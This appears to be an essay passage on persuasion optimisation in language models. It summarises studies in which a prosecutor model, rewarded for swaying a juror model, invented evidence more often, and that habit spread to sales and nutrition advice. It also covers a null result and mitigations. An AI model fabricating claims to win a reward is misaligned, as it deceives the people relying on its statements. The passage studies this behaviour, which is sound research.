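It is much less clear that the experiment shows selection among values. The audience selected messages, which the researchers used to change one model. No group of honest sellers lost influence to a group of dishonest ones. A model may also learn to write "silicone" because such details please readers, without coming to value deception or even detecting that the claim is false. The simulated customers also never came back, shared their experiences or sued, which is how real customers punish dishonest sellers.

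Later work found stronger effects in a setting where false claims are easier to identify. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model playing a prosecutor had to persuade another model, playing a juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. With a juror who was hard to convince, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The increase carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the training hadn't covered.

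Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether the claims they had invented were true. The models often accepted them as facts, and became worse at spotting the falsehoods as training went on. Some of the increase therefore came from confusion rather than a willingness to lie. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with greater persuasion, so the reward didn't favour only dishonesty.

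The effect doesn't always appear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change after 50 steps of similar training, whether the training rewarded business results or honesty. A different method, which trained the model on honest outcomes, made it lie less often. Both this work and the trial experiments used AI systems as judges, so some of their results may reflect the judges' blind spots.

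Wei and colleagues got the best balance by telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest methods. A developer that does this may end up with a somewhat less persuasive system. If its rivals don't do the same and buyers can't tell the difference, it could lose customers because it refuses to use dishonest methods. That would be selection on values, but researchers could observe it only by letting the honest sellers go bankrupt.
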